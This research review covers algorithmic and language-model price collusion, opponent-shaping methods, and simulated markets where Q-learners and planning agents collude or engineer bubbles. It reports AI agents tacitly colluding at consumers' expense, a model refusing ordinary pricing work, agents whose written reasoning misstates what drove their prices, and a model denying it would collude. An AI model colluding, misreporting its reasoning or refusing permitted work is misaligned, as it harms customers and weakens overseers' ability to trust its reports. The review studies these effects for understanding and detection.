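LOLA's formula assumes a naive rival, so each of two LOLA agents misjudges the other. In the pricing example, this happens to raise both sellers' profits. But if B's price is fixed at 1, A still raises its own to about 1.13 because its formula predicts that B will follow, and A's profit falls from 0.75 to 0.74. Assuming the wrong step size for the rival has a larger effect. If each of two LOLA sellers assumed that the other took steps three times as large, both would charge the monopoly price of 2. If they assumed steps six times as large, they would keep raising prices until nobody bought anything.

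*COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they expect to shape others without adapting to being shaped. As a result, they can move away from an outcome that would be stable for ordinary learners. COLA trains update rules that are consistent with each other. *LOQA* (2024) describes another fix, Stable Opponent Shaping, which blends LOLA with a more stable method with strong convergence guarantees.

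The mistake leads to large losses in the game of chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. In Lu and colleagues' version, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves earns 1 and the other loses 1, but both lose 100 if they crash. LOLA agents quickly learned to go straight so that the rival would learn to swerve. This worked against naive learners, and LOLA earned 0.94 per round. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96, about what they would get from crashing in 86% of rounds.

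LOLA also beat M-FOS in chicken, by 0.87 to −0.94, because M-FOS started from a random strategy and LOLA was already going straight after one update. When M-FOS could choose its starting strategy, it won by 0.5 to −1.5. Both results resemble commitment, where the first agent to make itself hard to influence gets the better outcome.

Newer shapers have the same weakness. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments between existing methods in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. M-FOS and SHAPER, a simplified version of M-FOS from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), tended to go straight in the game of chicken and did badly against copies of themselves. Lee and colleagues suggest this was because both had trained only against naive learners and had mainly learned to exploit.

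### Training against a mix of rivals

Agents are more likely to cooperate if they train against both naive learners and other shapers. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents using a new shaping method, COALA-PG, and agents using M-FOS trained against each other and against naive learners. The two methods earned almost equal rewards, 0.850 and 0.853. The paper predicts that COALA-PG would exploit LOLA, because COALA-PG could observe many complete LOLA learning runs, while LOLA couldn't observe COALA-PG's updates.

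In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents learned to cooperate with each other without any special shaping method. The agents were sequence models, which read the history of a 100-round game and can adapt to it without changing their parameters. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without knowing which it faced.

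The team then traced the cause in stages. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to work out its rival's strategy during a game and play a best reply. This made it exploitable, and a new agent trained against it learned to make it cooperate on unequal terms. When two of these exploiters trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation, and both ended up cooperating. When the agents knew from the start whom they were facing, or never trained against fixed strategies, they learned to defect.

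If this also held for pricing, a firm that trained its software against many kinds of competitor only to make it robust might unintentionally make it better at sustaining high prices. But Weis and colleagues' agents also played half their games against each other, and competing firms could do the same only in the live market or by sharing software.

Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to discover its own learning rule, which they call DUOS. After every 20-round match, the network uses the agent's own record and payoffs to adjust the agent's strategy. It has no access to the rival's strategy or payoffs. The training reward was total payoff over 100 matches, with no explicit objective of influencing how the rival learns.

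Against DUOS, a naive learner ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. To check that this came from shaping, the team replayed the games with DUOS fixed at its final strategy from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation depended on how DUOS kept changing its strategy.

Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds, and versions from separate training runs did about as well together. Q-learning sellers, by contrast, lost most of their high prices when paired with new partners with learning switched off. DUOS agents keep adjusting to whomever they meet, which may explain the difference. However, in training games between copies, Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of both payoffs. This directly rewarded cooperation between copies, an incentive that software working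 for two competing firms would lack.

### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the approach to language models, using Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters. In each round, a model reads a description of the game and the last round's moves and answers with a single letter for its action. The naive learner updates its parameters after every 20-round episode. The shaper, trained with a method called ShapeLLM, also sees a count of every outcome so far. It updates only once every five episodes, so its training rewards it for how the rival changes in between.

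The team used the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, with different payoffs from those above, and two other games. In matching pennies, one player wins if both show the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. In the stag hunt, both players earn most if they hunt a stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer.

| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Its naive rival |
|---|---|---|---|
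| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a changed payoff for the shaper | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated just enough to keep its rival cooperating, then slowly reduced its own cooperation. This worked whether the rival initially cooperated about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play didn't have the same effect, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the result.

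The naive rival could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, so its payoff of 0.10 also reflects how poorly it learned. A firm whose profit fell by 90% would probably notice and replace its software.

Shaping led to cooperation when the shaper benefited from it. In the stag hunt, 90% of naive pairs settled on hunting hares, while every shaper got its rival to hunt stags. In the altered prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues made mutual cooperation the shaper's best outcome but left the rival's payoffs unchanged. The shaper taught its rival to cooperate and cooperated in return. The experiments always paired a shaper with a naive learner, so they don't show whether two language-model shapers would cooperate with each other.

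### From matrix games to markets

These games are much simpler than markets. They have two players, two actions and payoffs that never change, whereas a seller can choose among many prices and faces uncertain demand and often several competitors. Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, failed even in the Coin Game, where it learned an ordinary update with no sign of shaping, probably because they had restricted the form its rule could take.

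Firms would also find it hard to train such agents. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, M-FOS needed about 2.8 million complete learning histories to learn to cooperate with itself in the prisoner's dilemma. A firm sees each real rival learn only once, so it would have to train against simulated rivals, which might not learn the way the real one does.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) tested shaping in a larger economic simulation, in which five companies and three investors face 100 years of climate risk. The method, Advantage Alignment, gives an agent extra credit for actions that benefit others when its own recent results have been good. Agents using it produced more total wealth than ordinary learners. But self-interest and the common good hardly conflicted in the original simulation, so the researchers first made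 spending on climate mitigation 70 times as effective. The companies also don't compete on price.

Studies of pricing have used simpler ways to influence a rival. In Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' study, firms influence each other only through their choice of learning rate. *Learning to Collude in a Pricing Duopoly* presents an algorithm that doesn't know how demand depends on price. The algorithm learns to collude with a copy of itself, and its prices converge to a best reply against certain other competitors. An algorithm like this would raise prices only if the rival adopted it too.

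*Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) describes a case closer to shaping, which Luc Rocher and colleagues named "adversarial collusion" in 2023. One seller exploits regularities in its competitors' pricing algorithms, and every seller's profit rises, so the competitors have little reason to object, like the follower in Brown and MacKay's market. Grondin and colleagues found that ordinary learning agents rarely all earned profits above the competitive level when their settings differed. High profits became more robust when an agent also learned to model its rivals and exploit their behavior.

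The same approach may also work on human rivals. *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018) reports laboratory experiments in which people competed against an extortion algorithm in a market where each firm chooses how much to produce. The algorithm made it profitable for its human rival to cut output. As play went on, total supply fell and the degree of collusion rose.

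## Experiments with language-model pricing agents

A language model's training text includes textbook economics, so a firm can let the model set prices immediately, without the long training that Q-learning requires. But the model's high prices are harder to explain than a Q-learner's, because the model has no table of learned values that a researcher could read.

### GPT-4 in the standard pricing game

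Fish and colleagues first tested whether five models could find the best price for a seller with no competitor. GPT-4 (version 0613) found it in all three of its runs, and the other four models never did. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, once explaining that pricing advice might take advantage of consumers. In a further test, GPT-4 found the best price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes from earlier rounds, but in only 6 of 12 when the team erased them.

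The team then put two GPT-4 agents in the standard pricing game without telling them the demand formula or that their competitor was also a computer program. Both versions of the instructions made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agents to explore different strategies. The "profit wording" added that they should not do anything that undermined profitability. The "undercutting wording" allowed risky or aggressive tests and included the reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither version mentioned retaliation or cooperation.

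Each version had 21 runs. With the undercutting wording, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69 and the profit index was about 0.55. With the profit wording, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.93, and total profit was close to the monopoly level. The undercutting wording gave the agents no new information. When the team asked whether a lower price usually sells more, agents with each wording answered yes 20 times out of 20. The extra sentences seem to have changed what the agents emphasised. A merchant could easily write either version without thinking about competition.

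A third wording told the agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit. In theory, less patient sellers should find high prices harder to sustain, but the average price was again 1.69. These agents were 1.7 times as likely to write about price wars as agents with the undercutting wording. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model give it more weight.

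The profit wording produced the highest prices when both sellers used it. When one seller used it and the other used the undercutting wording, both charged prices above the competitive level, but the seller with the undercutting wording charged less and earned more.

In February 2026 the team repeated the profit-wording experiment with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. The average price was 1.79 and the profit index was about 0.43. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, the index would have been about 0.89, so prices must have varied widely between runs or between the two sellers. The newer model still charged supracompetitive prices, but it earned less profit from them than GPT-4 had. In a follow-up study, Fish and other colleagues also found supracompetitive pricing, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

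### Do the agents avoid price wars?

The GPT-4 agents' plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were about avoiding one, and most came from agents with the profit wording. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early round, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and had the model choose again. Across 3,024 tests, the agents charged 0.039 more on average than they had in the original runs.

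When the team repeated the procedure with sentences about undercutting, prices fell by 0.038, so the effect depended on what the sentences said and not only on the erasing of the notes. The effect is small compared with the agents' total markup over the competitive price, which averaged about 0.22 with the undercutting wording. Each test covers only one early round, so it can't show how much of the eventual price comes from a concern about price wars.

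Fish and colleagues also looked for punishment in the agents' prices. In the later rounds, agents with the profit wording cut their price by about 0.01 in the round after a rival cut its price by 0.10. About half of any change in an agent's own price carried over to the following round. The team considers this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. However, these figures imply that a permanent cut of 0.10 would lower the other agent's price by only about 0.02. Ordinary competition would produce a larger response, since a seller making its best short-term reply would cut by about 0.04. A forced price cut, as in the Q-learning experiments, would be a stronger test.

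### Four models in eleven markets

Two copies of the same model might coordinate easily because they tend to make the same choices. Lee tested whether prices stay high when sellers use different models. The market had four sellers, a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, each its provider's cheapest, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. All received the same short instruction to maximise long-run profit and could see every seller's prices for the last 20 rounds. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, running each 20 times for 200 rounds, and measured the results over the last 50 rounds of each run.

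| Sellers | Profit index | Price index | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 1.33 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 1.78 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 1.03 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.68 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 1.01 | 2.06 | 1 |
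| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 0.30 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.30 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.11 | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers did not compete, but they still earned less than competitive profits. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, where most buyers leave the market. If all four sellers charge 3.00, each sells to fewer than 2% of buyers and earns 0.034 per round, less than half the competitive profit. The sellers' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices. Prices therefore followed whichever seller had last changed its price, and in two runs they drifted below cost.

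In four of the Gemini runs, all the sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. A seller that cut its price to about 1.79 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 0.54 per round, 16 times as much as it earned by staying. This resembles a self-confirming equilibrium, because no seller tested the belief that it had no reason to leave.

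Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The profit index averaged 0.31 across mixed markets and 0.40 across uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee attributes the variation among mixed markets to how each model behaves in roughly the first 30 rounds. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both then lowered their prices and largely stopped adjusting, so prices tended to stay where they were by then. Gemini opened and settled at the highest prices, which raised its partners' final prices too. Claude started lower and followed DeepSeek down. Most of the differences between markets are too uncertain to rely on individually. The clearest is that the market with one of each model was less profitable than the average uniform market.

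Gemini raised prices but earned the least of the three models that colluded. In its market with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent gap gave DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. Claude also earned more than Gemini. Any seller loses customers when a rival undercuts it, but after round 30, newly undercut Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time. This matches an older theory of price leadership, in which a leader keeps the price up by accepting fewer sales while its followers price just below it. GPT earned less than any of its partners because its price changes were badly timed.

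These high prices don't appear to depend on punishment. Claude responded to new undercuts even less often than Gemini, yet both sustained higher prices than DeepSeek, which cut its price more readily. If retaliation were supporting the prices, DeepSeek's would more likely have been the highest. But Lee did not force price cuts, so Claude and Gemini might respond more strongly to a large one.

### Differences in patience and information

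*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that differences between sellers weaken collusion. The experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, in the standard two-seller game. The instructions gave each agent a discount factor of either 0.95, for a patient seller, or 0, for one that counts only the current round's profit. A run ended when the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. Each pairing below had ten runs, and the last column shows what the profit index would be if both sellers charged the average price.

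| Pair | Average price | Above the competitive price | Implied profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 1.80 | 22% | 0.91 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 0.49 |
| Two impatient sellers | 1.47 | 0% | 0 |
| One sees its rival's past prices, one doesn't | 1.58 | 7% | 0.36 |
| Two patient sellers, one using a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 0.87 |

The patience result is consistent with Lee's. Lee compared each mixed market with the average of the corresponding uniform ones, and the mixed pair's 1.62 is close to 1.64, the average of 1.80 and 1.47. Replacing a patient seller with an impatient one lowered the price, but the difference between the two sellers had almost no additional effect. The pair with different model sizes supports Lee more directly, since it took longer to settle but charged nearly as much as two copies of the larger model.

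Unequal data is a different kind of change, because all of Lee's sellers could see each other's prices. Keppo and colleagues explain its effect with a trigger strategy in which a seller notices a rival's price cut only with probability ρ. The other seller will then hold the high price if

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{\pi^D-\pi^M+\rho\,(\pi^M-\pi^N)}$$

With ρ = 1 and the profits of the standard game, the formula gives the familiar threshold of 0.39 for δ. But a seller with a δ of 0.95 would hold the price even if its rival noticed only about 3% of cuts, and the agent without price data could still see its own sales fall. So the formula can't easily explain such a large drop in price. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the agent without price data chose 1.60 and stayed there. The other agent tried 1.65, got no response and settled at 1.55. The price stayed low because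 one agent never tried a higher price and didn't follow when its rival did.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) also find that prices depend on the information the agents have. Hiding the rival's price or replacing the round-by-round history with a summary lowered prices more than any other single change. Having the agents choose a set of probabilities instead of one price made little difference. The agents could sustain high prices even in a market for identical products, but only with the detailed history. With summaries and less frequent decisions, prices fell close to the competitive level.

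Keppo and colleagues repeated their main tests with GPT-5-mini, a newer model from OpenAI. Two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price, which implies a profit index of only about 0.14. Pairing a patient agent with an impatient one lowered the price to 2.00, and unequal data lowered it to 2.09. Keppo and colleagues count both results as weaker collusion, but these prices are closer to the monopoly price and imply much higher profit indexes, of about 0.97 and 0.83. Two impatient agents charged 1.05, barely above cost, and earned about a tenth of the competitive profit. GPT-5-mini exaggerated the instruction about patience and did not maximise profit over either a short or a long horizon.

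The results on the number of sellers also depend on the benchmark. Prices with three, four and five patient sellers are reported as 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive price, but all three percentages use the two-seller competitive price of 1.47. The competitive price falls as sellers join, to 1.37 with three, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Compared with those prices, the sellers charged about 46%, 23% and 15% more. Three sellers charged 2.00, the three-seller monopoly price. The five-seller runs never settled, but their prices did not become competitive either.

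### Language models against simpler software

A firm that adopts a language model may face rivals with older pricing programs. Bichler and colleagues paired a language-model agent with a program that raised its price by one step after every round with a sale and lowered it by one step after every round without one. From the third round, the agent matched the program's price. Because their prices were equal, the two split the customers, so the program counted each round as a sale and raised its price again, and the agent followed. By round 21 both were charging the highest price allowed. This was a single run, but it shows that an agent can quickly adapt to a predictable rival and raise both their prices.

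Slower learners were also vulnerable. In matches of 2,000 rounds against four standard learning algorithms, a language-model agent that saw only summaries of its results earned 71% to 72% of total profits, mainly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting at high prices. Markets made up only of such algorithms can take hundreds of thousands of rounds or more to become competitive, so the agent profited from a long period of poor play by its rivals.

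The advantage disappeared against an algorithm that used the language model's observed price to calculate what every alternative price would have earned. That algorithm priced one or two steps below the language model's high price and earned 71% of the profits over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the language model stopped charging the high price. A rival that keeps finding the most profitable undercut can thus exploit an agent that tries to raise the market price.

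Keppo and colleagues also paired their patient agent with Q-learners that had already trained against each other. The two sides never settled within 1,000 rounds. The final price was about 2% above the competitive price when the Q-learner's policy was frozen and about 8% above it when the Q-learner kept learning. Keppo and colleagues argue that Q-learners can't interpret a language model's attempts to cooperate. But frozen Q-learners also lose most of their high prices when paired with Q-learners they haven't trained with, so the low prices may be due more to the unfamiliar partner than to the difference in technology.

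### A pricing preference that sellers share

Sellers who use the same model can start at the same price before reacting to anything, as Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers did. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) examine what happens if the provider then retrains the shared model on the sellers' results. They describe the language model with two parameters. Propensity is its underlying tendency to recommend high prices, and output fidelity is how closely its actual recommendations follow that tendency.

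A simple example uses two prices from the standard game. In each round, the language model favors the monopoly price with probability θ and otherwise favors the competitive price. Each seller's recommendation independently matches the favored price with probability f, and both sellers follow their recommendations. Each earns 0.337 if both charge the monopoly price and 0.223 if both charge the competitive price. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 0.368 and the other 0.118. Retraining raises θ when high-price recommendations have earned more than low-price ones and lowers it when they have earned less.

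Suppose θ starts at one half. The two recommendations agree with probability

$$s=f^2+(1-f)^2$$

so a high recommendation earns 0.337s + 0.118(1 − s) on average, while a low one earns 0.223s + 0.368(1 − s). If f is 0.5, recommendations are unrelated to each other, and high ones earn 0.23 against 0.30 for low ones. Retraining therefore makes the model recommend lower prices. If f is 0.9, the recommendations agree 82% of the time, and high ones earn 0.30 against 0.25. Retraining then pushes prices up.

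At that fidelity, θ eventually settles near 0.95 if it starts above about 0.13, and falls to zero if it starts lower. If f is below about 0.8, low recommendations earn more whatever θ is, so prices always end up competitive. Cao and Hu find the same pattern in their own model, where competitive pricing is the only long-run outcome below a critical fidelity, but high prices can also last above it. Firms often configure language models to give consistent, reproducible answers, which raises fidelity and could unintentionally allow high prices to last. Cao and Hu also find that infrequent retraining helps sustain high prices.

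This process does not involve predicting a rival's reaction. Recommendations to charge a high price look successful because the other seller usually received the same advice. Similarly, in Banchio and Mantegazza's spontaneous coupling, two Q-learners can switch to a high price together. But the high price is vulnerable if sellers stop following the advice. A seller that ignored a high recommendation and charged the competitive price would earn 0.368 instead of 0.337 while its rival complied.

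The experiments don't yet show how much shared models and retraining contribute to high prices in practice. The models Fish and colleagues used weren't trained on their queries, so retraining can't explain the high prices they found. In Lee's experiment, the most profitable market combined models from two providers, so high prices don't require a shared model, although sharing one may make them more likely.

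### Auctions, quantities and simulated businesses

In another experiment, Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally. The highest bidder won and paid its own bid, so under competition both should bid the full value and earn nothing. When told that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, which left the auctioneer with about 77%. When told instead that higher bids win more often, the bidders earned less than 1%. As in the pricing game, a small change in the emphasis of the instructions had a large effect, though each version was run only 12 times.

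Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied a market where two firms choose how much of two products to supply, and prices fall as total supply rises. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. According to Lee, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents gradually divided the market without communicating, each withdrawing from the product that its rival made more cheaply. Competing firms would also specialise to some extent, but a firm with moderately higher costs would normally keep producing a little. Lee also cites later work by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in a similar market, where pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* describes a version with Gemini agents, designed to test how the language of the instructions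 affects coordination.

Agents that can message each other can also collude openly. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) placed agents in a market where buyers and sellers continually post offers. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But sellers that colluded more often earned less overall, probably because they missed sales by asking for more than buyers would pay.

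In longer simulations, agents run a whole business. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tests models by having them manage vending machines. In an earlier trial, an agent with 1,000 dollars ruined its business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was outperforming GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in the company's simulation. In a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location, which leads to price wars. Briefly's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agents also formed a cartel. Fish and colleagues note that the agents colluded by communicating, so the case is closer to an ordinary price-fixing agreement than to tacit collusion.

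In August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, which covers eight experiments in which several copies of Claude interacted in a shared environment. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), an article on the experiments, describes one in which three copies had contradictory tasks on the same server. As its title indicates, the agents reached a truce that did not help their users. By contrast, a truce between pricing agents would usually benefit the firms using them, while the firms' customers would pay more.

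### What the agents' notes reveal

Language-model agents explain their prices in writing, but these explanations may not reflect what produced the prices, so they don't settle whether the agents anticipate each other. In one run by Keppo and colleagues, the larger model's explanations mentioned avoiding price wars 97 times in the first 344 rounds. Similar language appears in many of the other experiments.

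The agents' notes can be a misleading guide to their prices. Among Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents, the prompt wording that led to more sentences about avoiding price wars also led to higher prices. Among Lee's models, the relationship was almost reversed. DeepSeek mentioned price wars in 53% of its notes and charged relatively low prices, while Claude mentioned them in only 4% and earned the highest profits of any model in a uniform market. DeepSeek agents also described the price they settled on as tacit collusion, even in runs where it was close to the competitive price. A search of the notes for the word "collusion" would have flagged some nearly competitive markets and missed most of the GPT markets, where buyers paid more than a monopolist would have charged.

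What agents write in their notes also depends on what they can see. In Bichler and colleagues' tests, 96% to 99% of notes discussed the rival when agents saw its prices and a detailed history. When agents saw only summaries without the rival's prices, 3% to 6% did. Agents with more information about their rivals may reason about them more, or they may just have more to write about. Bichler and colleagues also cite research in which reasoning models reached collusive outcomes with no sign of collusion in their written reasoning.

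Fish and colleagues' implanted sentences provide better evidence, because changing a plan changed the next price. The plan is therefore one cause of the agent's behavior, but it may not be a complete or accurate account of it. Asking the model directly is even less reliable. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude with competitors, it answered that it would not.

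## Simulated financial markets: collusion, bubbles and runs

Sellers in the pricing experiments set their own prices, but traders in a financial market choose only how much to buy or sell, and the price responds to everyone's combined orders. This makes it harder to tell whether a rival has stopped colluding. It also lets traders buy now to change what others will pay later, a strategy the sellers don't have.

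### Why informed traders hold back

The standard model of trading on private information comes from the economist Albert Kyle (1985). In it, informed speculators know what an asset is worth, while noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price at which it fills them. It raises the price when it sees heavy buying, because that suggests the speculators have good news. The more the speculators trade on their information, the less profit they make per share.

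Suppose two speculators know that an asset is worth $12 more than its current price. Every 1,000 shares of net buying raises the price by $1, and all trades take place at the new price.

| Situation | First buys | Second buys | Price rise | First's profit | Second's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own profit | 4,000 | 4,000 | $8.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 3,000 | 3,000 | $6.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
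| Only the second holds back | 4,500 | 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

The incentives are the same as in the pricing game, except that a small order takes the place of a high price. Other investors lose when the speculators place small orders, because the price then moves only halfway to the true value instead of two-thirds of the way.

In Kyle's full model, the market maker also adjusts to the speculators' restraint. The formulas imply that two speculators acting as a cartel earn about 6% more than two who compete. Under the cartel, each order also moves the price about 6% more, so the market is less liquid.

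### Two routes to collusion

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced the speculators with Q-learners and added investors who ignore news about the asset's value and buy more when it is cheaper. Each Q-learner could see the asset's value and price from the previous period, and all used the same algorithm and settings.

Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* compares the Q-learners' profits with those of a competitive benchmark and a perfect cartel. Profits were collusive when noise trading was low or high, but not at levels in between.

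With little noise trading, the Q-learners used a price trigger, much like one that the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described in 1984. They traded cautiously as long as the price stayed near its collusive level and aggressively after it moved too far away. In the example above, a cheating speculator raises the price by $7.50 instead of $6. Suppose the speculators punish any rise above $6.75. If noise trading typically moves the price by 50 cents (one standard deviation), they catch a cheat 93% of the time and punish 7% of the time when no one has cheated. If it typically moves the price by $5, these figures become 56% and 44%, so speculators who hold back are punished almost as often as those who cheat.

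To collude, speculators need both low noise and a profit worth protecting. In Kyle's model, halving the noise doubles the effect of each order on the price, which reduces the speculators' profit, because the market maker attributes more of the trading to informed traders. Dou and colleagues prove that rational speculators can't sustain collusion with price triggers if noise is high or prices closely track value. Collusion becomes possible when noise is low and many investors ignore information, because the speculators can then detect cheating and their orders don't move the price much.

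With a lot of noise, the Q-learners earned high profits because they learned badly. Suppose one speculator buys 4,000 shares. A second speculator earns 16,000 dollars on average if it also buys 4,000 shares, and 15,000 dollars if it buys 3,000 shares. In one round, noise traders push the price up by another 5 dollars, and the second speculator loses 4,000 dollars on a 4,000-share order. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for that order drops from 16,000 to 14,000 dollars, so it switches to the smaller order and stops finding out what the larger one earns.

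A lucky round has no such lasting effect. It would raise the estimate to 18,000 dollars, but the agent would then keep placing the larger order, and later results would bring the estimate back down until an unlucky round made the agent stop. Smaller orders have bad rounds too, but their profits vary less, so over time the agents are more likely to give up the larger ones. Once both buy 3,000 shares, each earns 18,000 dollars on average. Either could earn 20,000 dollars by going back to 4,000 shares, but its estimate for that order is too low for it to try. Dou and colleagues point out that this is a self-confirming equilibrium.

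Collusion through price triggers weakens as noise increases, while collusion through biased learning weakens as noise decreases, which would explain why neither kind occurs at moderate noise levels. Greater patience strengthens collusion through price triggers but has little effect on collusion through biased learning. With price triggers, the speculators profit mainly at the expense of investors who ignore information, and with biased learning they profit mainly from noise traders. In both cases, Dou and colleagues find that the market becomes less liquid and prices reveal less about value.

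As with the pricing agents, a response that looks like punishment doesn't prove that cheating is unprofitable. A full test would require calculating the best plan against each trained speculator, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did for sellers.

The results may also depend on the speculators using identical software. Dou and colleagues think identical software helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. They argue that no speculator would want a better algorithm, because its rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. But the first to upgrade would profit until the others caught up, like the first seller to cut its price. When Carissimo and colleagues let firms choose the settings of their own Q-learners, prices ended only slightly above the competitive level.

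More capable learners may also behave more like textbook investors. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) trained neural-network agents in a market with realistic patterns of returns. The agents' behavior was qualitatively similar to the best policy of an investor who knew exactly how the market worked, though the magnitudes differed.

Simple learning can distort prices even without noise or punishment. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025) proves that a market maker and a trader who both follow simple rules, such as gradient steps, can reach persistent overpricing in finite time when each maximises the market value of its portfolio. If the two together own some of the asset, a higher price makes both look richer, but they could not turn all of that gain into cash because selling would lower the price.

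### Planned bubbles

A basic Q-learner reacts to past results and has no model of how today's trade will affect tomorrow's price. In a second paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave their agents a planning module that provides such a model. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes the market, which includes feedback traders, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who have limited means to trade against mispricing.

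The planning agents learned to push prices away from the asset's true value together, let the feedback traders push them further, and then sell out together. In a simulated price path that Goldstein describes, the asset's true value rises first. The speculators buy more than the news justifies, the price overshoots, and it returns to the true value as they unwind their positions. Basic Q-learners in the same market didn't do this.

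A small example shows where the profit comes from. Suppose the asset's value hasn't changed and each 1,000 shares of net buying again raises the price by 1 dollar. Feedback traders buy 800 shares for every dollar the price rose in the previous round. In round 1, two speculators each buy 5,000 shares, which raises the price to 10 dollars above value.

| Round | Feedback traders buy | Price above value if neither speculator sells | Profit for each if both sell now | Profit for one that sells now alone |
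|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,000 | $18.00 | −$10,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 6,400 | $24.40 | $22,000 | $47,000 |
| 4 | 5,120 | $29.52 | $47,600 | $72,600 |
| 5 | 4,096 | $33.62 | $68,100 | $93,100 |

The longer the speculators can wait to sell, the weaker the feedback trading they need to make a profit. If they had to sell in round 2, feedback traders would need to buy more than 1,000 shares per dollar. If the speculators wait, the later purchases add up, and anything above 500 shares per dollar is eventually enough. At 1,000 or more, each round's price rise would be at least as large as the last, and the price would keep climbing until the feedback traders ran out of money. The planning agents in the simulations did settle on these destabilising strategies when feedback trading was strong.

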